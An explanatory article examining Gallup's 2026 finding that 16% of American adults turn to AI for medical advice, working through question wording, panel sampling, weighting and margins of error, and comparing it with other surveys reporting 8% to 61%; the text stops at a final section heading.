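# How Many Americans Get Medical Advice from AI Chatbots: Gallup's 16% Figure and How to Judge It

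## What Gallup asked and what it found

Gallup's *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*, published on February 12, 2026, reports that 16% of U.S. adults turn to artificial intelligence (AI) for medical information or advice, while 73% turn to doctors or other medical professionals at a practice they regularly visit. Gallup ran the survey online from November 20 to 26, 2025, using the Gallup Panel, a standing group of respondents it recruits by random selection from the population. Sixteen percent is about 42 million adults, based on West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which puts one in four adults at a little over 66 million.

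AI was one item on a list of sources, and Gallup reported a share for each:

| Source of medical information or advice | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Doctors or other medical professionals at a practice they regularly visit | 73% |
| Websites of established medical authorities, such as well-known hospitals or government health agencies | 53% |
| Friends or relatives who work in medicine | 33% |
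| Medical staff at walk-in clinics or emergency rooms | 30% |
| Friends or relatives who do not work in medicine | 20% |
| Medical websites without ties to major hospitals or government agencies | 20% |
| Books | 17% |
| AI | 16% |
| Social media | 16% |
| Health reports on TV news programs | 12% |
| Podcasts | 10% |
| None of the listed sources | 5% |

The shares for the eleven sources add up to 300%, so respondents could name more than one, and the average adult named three. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash and then shows it to the family doctor counts in both the 16% and the 73%, so the two groups can overlap.

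Some adults use both chatbots and their own doctor, but the two totals don't show how many. Besides the 73% who name their own doctor and the 5% who name no source, 22% of adults use only other sources, and that is enough to include all of the 16% who use chatbots. The overlap is clear from a further breakdown, in which Gallup sorted the public into four groups by their mix of sources. In the group where AI use is most common, 39% use chatbots and 74% consult a doctor, according to TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info*, a trade-press account of the survey. At least 13% of that group must therefore do both, and the real share is probably much higher. Gallup also found that 54% of all adults combine medical authorities with other kinds of source, while 41% rely exclusively or mainly on the authorities.

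Gallup's count of its sources is slightly inconsistent. Early in the report, it compares doctors with "the other 10 sources", which makes eleven and matches the list. Near the end, it says the remaining 5% of Americans use none of "the 12 information sources". Perhaps someone at Gallup counted "none" as a twelfth answer, or the survey included a twelfth source for which the text gives no share. A missing source would not affect the 16% figure unless it was something like search engines, which could have drawn answers away from AI.

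### The wording of the question

Gallup does not quote its question in the text of the report. The closest paraphrase is in *Where do Americans get their medical advice?* (2026), a slideshow from Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians. It reports that people told Gallup "which, if any, sources they go to for medical information and advice". The slideshow also gives the heading for these results, "Americans' Go-To Sources for Medical Information".

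If the question was worded anything like that, it was about habit, since a go-to source is one that a person returns to. Someone who tried a chatbot once out of curiosity might well leave the AI item blank but would have to say yes to a survey asking about any use at all. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a figure for any use, 25%, from a survey that Gallup and the nonprofit West Health ran on the same panel in the same autumn.

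The question also has no reference period, the span of time a question covers, at least in the paraphrases. Raynes and Maese's figures on why people use AI cover people who had done so in the past 30 days, and the polling company YouGov asked about the last three months. "Go to" and "turn to" are in the present tense, so each respondent has to decide how far back to count. This probably helps doctors in the ranking. A patient who sees the same doctor once a year will readily call the doctor a source they turn to, but a question about the past 30 days would miss most of those visits.

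Gallup's phrase "information or advice" covers two different things. Health information is general, such as a drug's known side effects or what a high reading on a blood test usually means. Medical advice is about what a particular person should do, such as whether to stop taking the drug or go to an emergency room tonight. A chatbot conversation can move from information to advice within a couple of messages. Both uses are common enough to show up in surveys. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) describes people who use chatbots to help make their own diagnoses and people who want to learn more about lab results. Gallup's 16% includes both uses, so it is not an estimate of how many Americans let a chatbot tell them what to do.

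The word "medical" in Gallup's question may have lowered its figure, because many people would call a question about protein or running a health question but not a medical one. In the West Health survey, nutrition or exercise was the most common subject among people who had recently used AI for health, at 59%, just ahead of physical symptoms at 58%.

### What counts as AI

The wording of the AI item is also uncertain. Gallup's text names no product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. It uses "AI" where it lists the shares and "AI chatbots" where it describes the group that uses them most. The difference matters because the two terms don't cover the same thing.

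An AI chatbot is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers typed or spoken questions in conversation. The user opens it on purpose and describes a problem in ordinary sentences. The user can then add an age or a list of medicines, ask what a term means, or object to the answer, and the chatbot uses the earlier exchange in its next reply. An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its links. A person who types "knee pain stairs" into Google may want only web pages but get a summary as well.

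People generally know when they have used a chatbot, but they may read a search summary without thinking of it as using AI. KFF, a health policy research organization, measured use and exposure separately in a poll from early 2026. It found that 39% of adults report actively using AI tools several times a week or more, while eight in ten report coming across AI.

Raynes and Maese found that 61% of people who had used AI for health questions named general conversational systems such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% named AI inside web searches, such as Google's summaries. Many had evidently used both, but 39% did not name a conversational system, and most of them presumably used search summaries. A survey that counts any contact with AI will therefore count more people than a survey about chatbots, even if both question the same people on the same day.

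Gallup's reported list has no item for search engines, although 71% of respondents in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania said they often or occasionally get health information from search engines such as Google or Bing. In Gallup's survey, these people could have chosen AI, one of the two kinds of medical website, or none of the three. If the item read "AI", some of the 16% may be people who read AI summaries in search results and have never opened a chatbot. If it read "AI chatbots such as ChatGPT", the 16% is nearly all chatbot users, and people who rely on search summaries are counted among the website readers. YouGov's categories are less ambiguous because they list search engines separately and describe the AI category as "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude".

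The base of the 16%, meaning the group it is a share of, is clearer. It is all US adults, including those who had no medical question and those who never use AI. The 16% should not be compared with a percentage of AI users, which will nearly always look larger. A KFF finding shows how much the base matters. Of the people who have used AI for their physical or mental health, 41% say they have uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool or chatbot, and those same people make up 13% of all adults.

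### Gallup's conclusion and the press

Gallup concludes that "doctors remain the cornerstone of medical information for most Americans", followed by hospital-affiliated websites and other medical authorities. The survey supports this well if "cornerstone" means the most widely used source, since doctors lead the next source by 20 points. Health care providers also came first in a differently worded Pew Research Center survey from October 2025. It found that 85% of Americans get health information from them at least sometimes, compared with 60% from major health websites such as WebMD or Mayo Clinic. PBS reported that the figure for AI chatbots in Pew's survey was about two in ten.

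Gallup's question let people name any number of sources, so it cannot show which one they tried first, although the report's opening line calls the doctor Americans' "first stop" for medical advice. YouGov did measure which source people tried first for health information over the last three months, and search engines (24%) and healthcare professionals (22%) were about level. Gallup's shares also don't show how often people use a source or how much weight they give to what they learn there. Someone who sees a doctor once a year and asks a chatbot every week is counted once under each.

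Gallup's published shares measure use, which is a poor guide to trust. In the West Health survey, only a third of the people who had recently used AI for health information said they trusted it. Much of the press coverage still treated Gallup's list as a contest that doctors had won. TechTarget's headline compared the 73% of "patients" who ask doctors with "only" 16% who ask AI, though Gallup's percentages are of adults, not patients. TechTarget also concluded that the doctor is still the most trusted source of medical information, and Freedman (2026) put trust in the headline, *Americans Are Still Reluctant To Trust AI for Health Advice*.

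Freedman also says AI seems to be a last resort, although it ties with social media on Gallup's list and ranks above TV news and podcasts. *America's Top 5 Sources for Health Advice* (2026), a bulletin from the Pennsylvania hospital association HAP, lists only the top five sources, so it gives no figure for AI.

Freedman's figure of approximately 80,000 people surveyed is almost certainly the number Gallup could have invited by email. Gallup gives no sample size in the text of its report, but on a page about how its panel works, it says the panel has about 100,000 members, of whom about 80,000 can receive a web survey by email. Far fewer probably answered, since the West Health survey, which stayed open for eight weeks on the same panel, drew a little more than 5,500 responses.

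Gallup surveyed people in November 2025, so the 16% also excludes any use of the health-specific chatbots that AI companies announced a few weeks into 2026. TechTarget lists Claude for Healthcare and Amazon One Medical's Health AI assistant among them, and Freedman describes ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps.

Later surveys point to wider use. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% of adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users. Neither KFF nor NORC repeated Gallup's question, so their results can't be used to update the 16% figure directly.

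## Checking who was asked and how precise 16% is

Gallup's 16% is an estimate from a sample of the roughly 264 million US adults. Its accuracy depends on how Gallup found the people who answered and how many there were.

### From a random address to a finished survey

Nobody can join the Gallup Panel just by signing up. Since 2004, Gallup has recruited members by calling randomly generated phone numbers or writing to households picked at random from a list of addresses. People who join by mail must enter a single-use ID. Gallup (2022) says in its panel FAQ that these rules keep out bots and professional survey takers. Gallup does let members add other adults in their household, but it typically selects only one adult per household for any one survey.

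Most people invited to the panel never join. Gallup put the typical recruitment rate at about 10% in 2022. Members also drop out, most often those who are under 30, have no education beyond high school, are Black or Hispanic, or speak Spanish. Gallup replaces them through monthly phone recruiting and three or four mailings a year, which it usually aims at groups it is short of.

Address lists also miss some homes. NORC, which runs a competing panel, sends staff to list homes in person in selected areas. It says this raises its coverage of the population from 92% to 97%, mainly by adding rural households.

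For a single survey, Gallup usually invites a random selection of members, drawing more heavily on groups that answer less often. This method is called stratified sampling. According to Gallup (2026), it has also routinely sent invitations or reminders by text message since 2025. About 62% of members have agreed to receive texts. Younger, Black and Hispanic members are among the most likely to agree, which should help Gallup reach some of the groups it loses fastest.

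Gallup said in 2022 that about 40% of invited panel members answer a 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. For a large health care survey in the summer of 2025, West Health-Gallup's *Methodology* reports a response rate of 51% among panel members and 6% among people who received an unsolicited letter.

A published response rate often covers only the last step. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Yam reports, 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members invited took part, or 86%. But only 12% of the people Pew originally approached had answered its recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active members in June. Multiplying the four rates gives the cumulative response rate:

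0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.03, or 3%

The 86% is high partly because the people least inclined to answer surveys had already refused or left. Multiplying Gallup's 10% by its 40% to 51% gives 4% or 5%, before accounting for members who dropped out. The gap between the two panels is therefore much smaller than the gap between 86% and 40%.

### Weighting the answers

The people who answer a poll never match the population exactly, so pollsters give some answers more weight than others. Suppose 20% of adults are under 30 but only 10% of respondents are. Each young respondent then counts as two people, and each older respondent as 0.89 (80 divided by 90). If 30% of the young respondents and 12% of the older ones use AI for medical advice, the raw result is 13.8% and the weighted result is 15.6%.

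Gallup first applies a base weight to correct for members' different chances of being picked. It then adjusts the sample to match the Current Population Survey, the Census Bureau's monthly household survey, on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Pollsters usually do this by raking, which means matching the sample on one trait, then the next, and repeating the cycle until all the traits match.

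Weighting cannot correct for differences between panel members and other people in the same group, so it matters which traits define the groups. If the under-30s who join survey panels use AI more than other people their age, counting them twice makes the error worse. Pew and KFF both weight on how often people use the internet, which is related to using AI. Gallup's standard list of weighting traits for the panel doesn't include internet use, although Gallup says it may make other adjustments for a particular study. If heavy internet users were overrepresented in November, weighting on age and education would have removed only part of the excess.

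### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(design effect)

p is the result as a fraction, here 0.16, and n is the number of respondents. If a pollster repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure, provided that chance was the only source of error.

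The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Unequal weights raise it because a few respondents then have a large influence on the result. A common approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the example with the under-30s, that is 0.10 × 2² + 0.90 × 0.89², or about 1.1. Real surveys adjust for many traits at once, which can make the factor much larger.

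Without a published sample size, the margin for the 16% has to rest on an illustration. Take 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 2:

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) × √2 = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The range would then be about 13% to 19%. With as many respondents as the West Health survey, which used the same panel, and the design effect implied by its published figures, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points.

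Readers can calculate a survey's design effect from its published sample size and margin of error. West Health reports 5,660 respondents and a maximum margin of 2.1 points. The maximum is the margin for a result of 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. A simple random sample of 5,660 would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 5,660), or 1.3 points, at that result. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.1 / 1.3)², or about 2.6.

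For comparison, Marquette Law School (2026) published a design effect of 1.1 for a web poll that July. The 2025 West Health-Gallup survey had one of 3.3, mainly because Gallup wanted results for every state. It interviewed 335 people in Alaska and 441 in California, so each Californian has to count for far more than each Alaskan in the national figures. Gallup (2026) gave a margin of error of 4 points for a telephone poll of 1,001 people in May. That margin is rounded, so the design effect could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

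Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health-Gallup, summer 2025 | 19,535 | 1.3 | 3.3 (published) | about 5,900 |
| West Health, late 2025 | 5,660 | 2.1 | 2.6 (calculated) | about 2,200 |
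| Yam, June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.8 | 1.2 (calculated) | about 3,000 |
| Marquette Law School, July 2026 | 1,076 | 3.2 | 1.1 (published) | about 980 |

Pew's survey was thus more precise than West Health's, with some 2,200 fewer respondents.

The stated margin of error is calculated for a result of 50%, so it is too wide for a result like 16%, where p(1 − p) is smaller. Multiplying by 0.73 corrects for this and reduces West Health's margin from 2.1 points to 1.5.

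Each percentage point is about 2.6 million adults, so the illustrative margin of 3.2 points turns the 42 million estimate into a range of 34 million to 51 million. A headline that gives only the 42 million implies more precision than the survey has. Doctors' 20-point lead over the websites of medical authorities is far larger than the margin, but the one-point gap between books and AI could easily be chance.

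### Smaller groups, wider margins

A percentage is less precise when it is based on fewer people, and many of the most quoted findings about AI and health describe only the people who use it. KFF gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for its full sample of 1,343 adults, 6 points for the 458 who had used AI for health information in the past year, and 8 points for the 234 who had used it for mental health. The finding that 41% of AI health users have uploaded personal medical information therefore has a range of about 35% to 47%.

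A group a quarter the size of the sample usually has twice the margin of error. The design effect can also differ between groups. Pew's June survey included 540 Asian adults and 349 Black adults, yet the margin was 5.9 points for both. Pew had invited every eligible Asian member of its panel, and the weights needed to correct for this oversampling removed much of the precision that the extra interviews would otherwise have added.

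Gallup's own breakdown has the same problem. The group that uses AI most makes up 25% of adults, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 250 of them. With a design effect of 2, the margin of error on the 39% of that group who use chatbots would be almost 9 points. West Health's estimate of 14 million skipped visits to providers is also based only on recent users, so the survey's overall margin of 2.1 points understates the estimate's uncertainty.

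### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in who gets sampled. A survey of a million people could have a tiny margin of error and still be wrong because it consistently missed the same kind of person.

People without internet access are the clearest example of a group the November survey could have missed, because Gallup ran it online. For the overlapping West Health survey, Gallup also mailed printed questionnaires to panel members without regular internet access. In its 2022 answers, Gallup said that reaching people offline is especially important when the topic may be related to internet use, and gave access to online health resources as one example.

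Leaving out offline adults probably makes the figure slightly too high. If 5% of adults are offline and none of them consult AI, then 16% of online adults is 15.2% of all adults, a difference of about 2 million people. Weighting older or less educated web respondents more heavily doesn't correct this, because they are all online.

People who decline surveys are a harder problem, because nobody knows what they would have answered. The error equals the share of people who are missing multiplied by the difference between them and those who took part. With 96% missing, the error is almost as large as the difference itself. If 16% of panel members use AI for medical advice but only 13% of similar people outside the panel do, the true figure is about 13%, and surveying more panel members would not reveal it. A low response rate causes little error if, after weighting, the two groups would give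 similar answers.

Gallup has some evidence that they are alike, at least on health care. In the 2025 state survey, it compared panel members with people it had contacted by letter, using questions it had asked many times before. It found no large or consistent differences in the ten states with the most mixed samples. This suggests that answering many surveys has not made panel members unusual, but it is weaker evidence about people who refuse, since only 6% of those who received letters responded. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on presidential approval ratings, raises the same doubt about Gallup's telephone polls. It lists the traits that Gallup weights on and asks whether they are enough to correct for nonresponse.

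Respondents can also misremember. Some may forget a two-minute exchange with a chatbot, which lowers the count, while others may remember one from last year as recent, which can raise it. The net effect is hard to guess. These errors probably matter less for a question about habits, like Gallup's, than for one about the past 30 days.

### Panels that people join on their own

Many polls about AI and health use opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, usually online and for a reward. YouGov (2025), for example, ends an article on one of its polls by inviting readers to join its panel "and get paid to share your thoughts." The margin-of-error formula requires knowing each adult's chance of being included, which the pollster cannot know for an opt-in panel.

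Researchers test the two kinds of panel by asking questions whose answers they can check, for example against government records or large official surveys, and measuring how far each panel misses. Jenny Marlar, Gallup's director of survey research, writes in a methodology post that all current research has found randomly selected samples to be more accurate. Marlar cites a 2011 study by Yeager and colleagues, which compared telephone surveys with internet surveys of both kinds, and a 2018 study by MacInnis and colleagues that repeated and extended it. Gallup has a commercial interest in its own panel, but it also uses opt-in samples, including for some studies it publishes.

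Part of the trouble with opt-in surveys is that some respondents rush through to collect the reward, or lie in the opening questions to qualify. Bots are a growing problem too. Gallup also found in experiments that opt-in respondents are more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions.

This last habit inflates estimates of uncommon behavior, such as Gallup's 16%, the most. If 5% of respondents say yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully, a true 16% becomes 20%, while a true 73% rises only to 74%. Weighting can't remove these bogus answers. Pew warned in 2024 that opt-in polls can mislead, especially about young people and Hispanic adults. Marlar objects that Pew didn't try to filter out poor-quality responses, as a careful pollster would.

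Opt-in firms rely on broad recruitment and heavier weighting. For a December 2025 poll of registered voters, Harris Poll (2025) drew on many panels so that no single one would have much influence. It weighted where necessary on income, employment, household size, party and ideology, among other traits, and adjusted for how likely people were to be online. YouGov weights on past presidential vote and on the party respondents named around the time of the 2024 election. Opt-in surveys are fast and cheap, and they can reach rare groups that a random sample would include few of. A randomly recruited panel is also largely self-selected when only 3% of the people first approached end up answering.

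That last point is partly right, but random recruitment still helps. Pew and Gallup know whom they invited and can correct for unequal chances of selection, and nobody can sign up for their panels to earn money. Opt-in firms have to rely on their weighting variables to account for every way volunteers differ from other people. Enthusiasm for new technology could well be one of those differences, and standard demographic weights don't measure it.

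Opt-in polls often state a margin of error anyway, but it deserves little weight. Harris gave ±1.99 points for 2,204 respondents. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.09 points, so the stated figure can't include the effect of the poll's weighting.

Harris also surveyed 2,057 adults online from February 26 to March 2, 2026, for Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026). KFF surveyed a randomly recruited sample during the same days and found about half that level of use, 32%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the questions differed, so the recruitment method may explain only part of it.

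Press coverage rarely mentions which kind of panel a pollster used, so readers usually have to check the methodology note. The terms "probability-based," "address-based sampling" and "random-digit dialing" all indicate random recruitment. Some firms write only that they used an "online, representative sample." Gallup considers that description inadequate because it can also be applied to an opt-in sample weighted to census figures.

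## Why other surveys report anything from 8% to 61%

Between October 2025 and July 2026, pollsters ran at least ten national surveys on how many Americans use AI for health questions. The headline figures range from 8% to 61%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

The Pew Research Center ran three of the ten surveys. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people get health information from each of seven sources. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers what people use chatbots for in general, and Yam covers eight health and medical reasons for using them. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) gives the result of a NORC survey. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*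 describes a survey by Rock Health, a digital health venture fund.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Panel | What the question counted | Reference period | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 | Opt-in | Turning to AI tools first for health information | Last three months | 8% |
| Gallup | Nov. 2025 | Not given | Probability-based | Turning to AI for medical information or advice | None given | 16% |
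| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 2026 | 5,119 | Probability-based | Using chatbots "to get medical advice" | Ever | 20% |
| Pasquini and colleagues (Pew) | Oct. 2025 | 5,111 | Probability-based | How often people get health information from chatbots | None given | 7% often, 22% at least sometimes, 40% at least rarely |
| West Health | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | 5,660 | Probability-based | Using an AI tool or chatbot for physical or mental healthcare information or advice | Unclear | 25% |
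| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | Oct. 2025 | 1,096 | Probability-based | Using AI at least once to get health information | Ever | 27% |
| KFF | Feb.–March 2026 | 1,343 | Probability-based | Seeking physical or mental health information or advice from AI | Past year | 32% |
| Fierce Healthcare (Rock Health) | Dec. 2025 | 8,000 | Not given | Using chatbots to find health information | Not given | 32% |
| Yam (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 | Probability-based | Using chatbots for any of eight health and medical reasons | Ever | 34% |
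| Merck Manuals (Harris) | Feb.–March 2026 | 2,057 | Opt-in | Using AI tools for medical information | Not given | 61% |

The lowest and the highest figures both come from opt-in panels, so the type of panel can't explain the order of the table.

### One panel, two results

The best evidence that wording matters comes from Gallup's own panel. Gallup's November survey put AI use at 16%, and the West Health survey put it at 25%, a difference of about 24 million adults. Growth in use can't explain the gap, because Gallup's survey ran from November 20 to 26 and West Health's from October 27 to December 22, so their midpoints were a day apart.

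Chance can't explain the nine-point gap either. The margin of error for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. West Health's margin at 25% is about 1.8 points. Gallup's is unknown, but assuming the illustrative 3.2 points for 1,000 respondents, the margin for the difference is 3.7 points. If Gallup had only 500 respondents, it would be about 5 points, still well below nine.

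Both surveys used the same panel, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the gap. West Health gave offline members paper questionnaires, which should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

The likeliest cause is the questions, which differed in at least four ways:

| | Gallup | West Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Turns to AI | Has used AI |
| Subject | Medical information or advice | Physical or mental healthcare information or advice |
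| Technology | "AI" in the published list | "AI tool or chatbot" |
| Setting | One of at least 11 sources | AI alone |

The difference in subject or the difference in technology alone could explain the gap. If the 61% of recent users who named a conversational system to Raynes and Maese are typical of everyone in the 25%, then about 15% of adults used such a system, which nearly matches Gallup's figure. Gallup's respondents may have thought of chatbots when they read "AI" and left out search summaries.

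Of the recent users in West Health's survey, 58% had asked about physical symptoms, which also comes to about 15% of adults. If the rest had asked only about nutrition or exercise, the word "medical" could explain the whole gap. That assumption is extreme, because some of them surely asked about a drug or a diagnosis.

Adding these two effects would count some people twice, such as those who only read a search summary about protein. To measure each effect, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and change one part of the question at a time.

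The period the 25% covers is also unclear. Raynes and Maese write that a quarter of Americans "have used" AI for this purpose, without giving a time limit, while PBS says the figure covers the past 30 days. If PBS is right, the gap is even more striking, because a 30-day limit should have made West Health's figure lower.

### First choice, habit or any use

YouGov asked the narrowest question in the table, and its 8% includes only people who turned to AI before any other source. Someone who googles a symptom and then asks ChatGPT counts under search engines.

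The same YouGov survey found that 18% had used AI tools to understand symptoms, more than twice the share who tried AI first. YouGov describes the 18% in one place as a share of Americans and in another as a share of people who had used AI for health. Only the first is plausible, because 58% of recent users in West Health's survey had asked about symptoms, and it's hard to see why YouGov's users would be so different.

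A survey that asks how often people do something can produce several headline figures. Pasquini and colleagues found that 7% of adults get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. Their report leads with the 22% who do so at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* leads with the 7%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Two Polls Find Declining Trust In and Use of AI* says that only around 20% "have used" chatbots to gather information, but the correct figure is about 40%, because it should include the 18% who use them rarely.

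Pew's scale also helps to show what Gallup's respondents meant by "turn to." Pew asked its question a month before Gallup did, and four of its sources roughly match items on Gallup's list:

| Source | Pew: often or extremely often | Gallup: turn to | Pew: at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors or other health care providers | 51% | 73% | 85% |
| Major or authoritative health websites | 23% | 53% | 60% |
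| Social media | 11% | 16% | 36% |
| AI | 7% | 16% | 22% |

All four of Gallup's figures fall between Pew's two. The descriptions don't match exactly, since Gallup asks about doctors at a practice the person regularly visits and Pew's websites include WebMD. Still, the pattern suggests that people say they "turn to" a source when they use it more than occasionally but not necessarily often. Gallup's 16% would then leave out many occasional users. If Pew's 40% is right, at least 24% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information at some point without counting AI among the sources they turn to.

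The answer choices can matter as much as the question. NORC and Pew surveyed randomly recruited panels within two weeks of each other in October 2025. Burke-Garcia reports that 27% of NORC's respondents had used AI at least once to get health information, while Pew's answers imply 40%, even though Pew asked only about chatbots. Pew offered "rarely" as an answer, which someone who half-remembered one conversation could easily choose. NORC's respondents had to decide whether they had used AI, and those who hadn't could say that they might in the future, so the same person could easily answer "no" there.

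### How far back the question goes

A longer reference period should catch more people. The headline figures don't show this clearly because so much else differs between the surveys, but five of them also asked about the same specific use, finding out about symptoms:

| Survey | Reference period | Adults who used AI for symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| West Health | Past 30 days | About 15% (calculated) |
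| YouGov | Last three months | 18% |
| KFF | Past year | 27% |
| Yam | Ever | 25% |
| Merck Manuals | Not given | 29% |

The share rises from 15% over one month to 18% over three months and 27% over a year. KFF's question was slightly broader than the others because it included general information about health conditions. Growth in use may also have contributed, since the West Health survey is the oldest of the five. But YouGov's survey is the newest, and its figure is well below KFF's and Pew's.

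Asking whether people have ever used a chatbot for medical advice, rather than in the past year, makes no visible difference to the results. ChatGPT has been public only since late 2022, and many of its users started recently, so most people who have ever asked it about a symptom have probably done so in the past year.

The five figures for symptoms also vary much less than the headline figures. The highest symptom figure is about twice the lowest, while the highest headline figure is nearly eight times the lowest. KFF and Pew also found similar shares for other specific uses. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care, and Pew found 15%. For understanding test or lab results, KFF found 19% and Pew about 20%, although KFF's item also covered diagnoses. People can probably remember whether they asked a chatbot about a blood test more easily than they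 can decide whether AI is one of their sources of medical advice.

Some pollsters ask how often people use AI for health. KFF's later poll put monthly use for health information at 29%, 3 points below its earlier figure for any use in the past year. This could mean that most users return often, but the two polls also differed in wording and date. Rock Health's results also suggest frequent use, with 64% of AI users asking it health questions at least weekly, according to Fierce Healthcare. If that means 64% of the 32% who use chatbots for health, about 20% of adults do so at least weekly.

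That is almost three times Pew's 7% for "often" or "extremely often." Some of the difference may come from the samples, but the frequency labels are also vague. Someone who asks one health question a week might well call that "sometimes."

### Medical advice or health information

In a Pew survey conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults use chatbots to get medical advice. KFF ran its survey the following week, from February 24 to March 2, and found that 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health in the past year. This is another nine-point gap that growth can't explain, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

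KFF's wording was broader than Pew's. It covered information as well as advice, physical health as well as medicine, and "AI tools" as well as chatbots. But KFF also set a time limit, which Pew did not, and that should have lowered its figure.

Whether a survey counts diet and exercise can make a large difference to its result. Pew listed them separately from medical advice in February, and 20% of adults said they used chatbots for diet and fitness information. Some people use chatbots for both, so the share who use them for at least one is between 20% and 40%. A question about "health information" could capture most of that group, while a question about "medical advice" could capture only about half. Harris included nutrition in its list of medical uses, which helps explain its high total.

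In KFF's poll, 29% had used AI for physical health and 16% for mental health, but 13% had used it for both, so including mental health raised the total by only 3 points, to 32%. A survey that asks only about mental health can get a much lower figure, and that figure also depends on the wording. Pew found that 10% of adults use chatbots for "emotional support or advice," compared with KFF's 16% for information or advice about mental health. Looking up the symptoms of depression would count in KFF's figure but probably not in Pew's.

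### Chatbots, AI tools and search summaries

Harris's 61% is higher than the share of Americans who use a chatbot for any purpose. Pew put that share at 49% in February 2026, a few days before Harris began its poll. If both surveys were accurate, at least 12% of adults must have used some other kind of AI for medical information.

AI search summaries are the most obvious explanation. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read them, 30% don't, and 10% aren't sure. KFF found that 68% had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and notes that many of them may have seen AI-written results without looking for them. Someone who read a summary about back pain could truthfully tell Harris that they had used an AI tool for medical information.

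The other possibility is that Harris's opt-in sample included too many people who use AI. Both explanations could be true, and the published results don't show how much each contributed to the figure. Either way, 61% is a poor estimate of how many people ask chatbots about their health.

A survey's health figure can't exceed the share of people who say they use the technology it names. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) first asked whether people ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Only the 51% who said yes were asked about health, so Pew's health figure could not exceed 51%. West Health asked about any "AI tool or chatbot," and about 70% of adults said they had used one for some purpose. Its limit was much higher, but its health figure was 25%, lower than Pew's 34%.

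### One box on a list, or a list of uses

Surveys that ask about several sources commonly use either a tick-list, where people mark every item that applies, or a separate question for each item. Someone who skims a tick-list can leave a box empty without thinking about it, and the pollster will count that as a no. Separate questions make people consider every item.

Gallup probably used a tick-list, since the paraphrase in Medical Economics includes "which, if any", a phrase that usually introduces one. Its respondents named an average of three sources out of eleven. Pew's October survey asked about each of seven sources separately, and people got information at least sometimes from an average of 3.6 of them. The difference is consistent with tick-lists producing fewer positive answers, but the two surveys also offered different sources and set different thresholds.

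Separate questions can instead overstate the share, because some respondents say yes to everything. The true share may therefore lie between the results of the two formats.

A list of uses also reminds people of things they have done. Pew's surveys from February and June 2026 show how large this effect could be. Both used the same panel and the same opening question about chatbots, and overall chatbot use barely changed, from 49% to 51%. In February, 20% of adults said they used chatbots to get medical advice. In June, 34% said yes to at least one of eight health and medical reasons for using them.

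Someone who says no to "medical advice" may still say yes to "figure out what's causing symptoms" or "help understand lab results." Some of the eight items are also very broad. Getting health information "quickly," the most common answer at 28% of adults, could describe almost any health question put to a chatbot. The other seven items added 6 points to the total. Health use may have grown a little in the four months between the surveys, but overall chatbot use was almost flat, so growth is unlikely to explain most of the 14-point increase.

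The effect appears to be larger in Harris's poll. The most common use Merck Manuals reports is getting information about a specific condition or disease, at 33%. If the 61% counts everyone who chose at least one use, the other uses added 28 points. Totals like this grow as the list of uses gets longer and more varied, so pollsters with different lists can get very different totals even when people's habits are the same.

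Mistakes also add up over a long list. Suppose 2% of the people who have never used AI for health say yes to any given item by accident. With eight items, and assuming the mistakes are independent, the share who say yes at least once is:

1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15, or 15%

This is probably a minor problem in Pew's survey, because nearly everyone who gave one reason also gave others, and people who gave a reason by accident would more often have given only one.

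### Percentages of the wrong group

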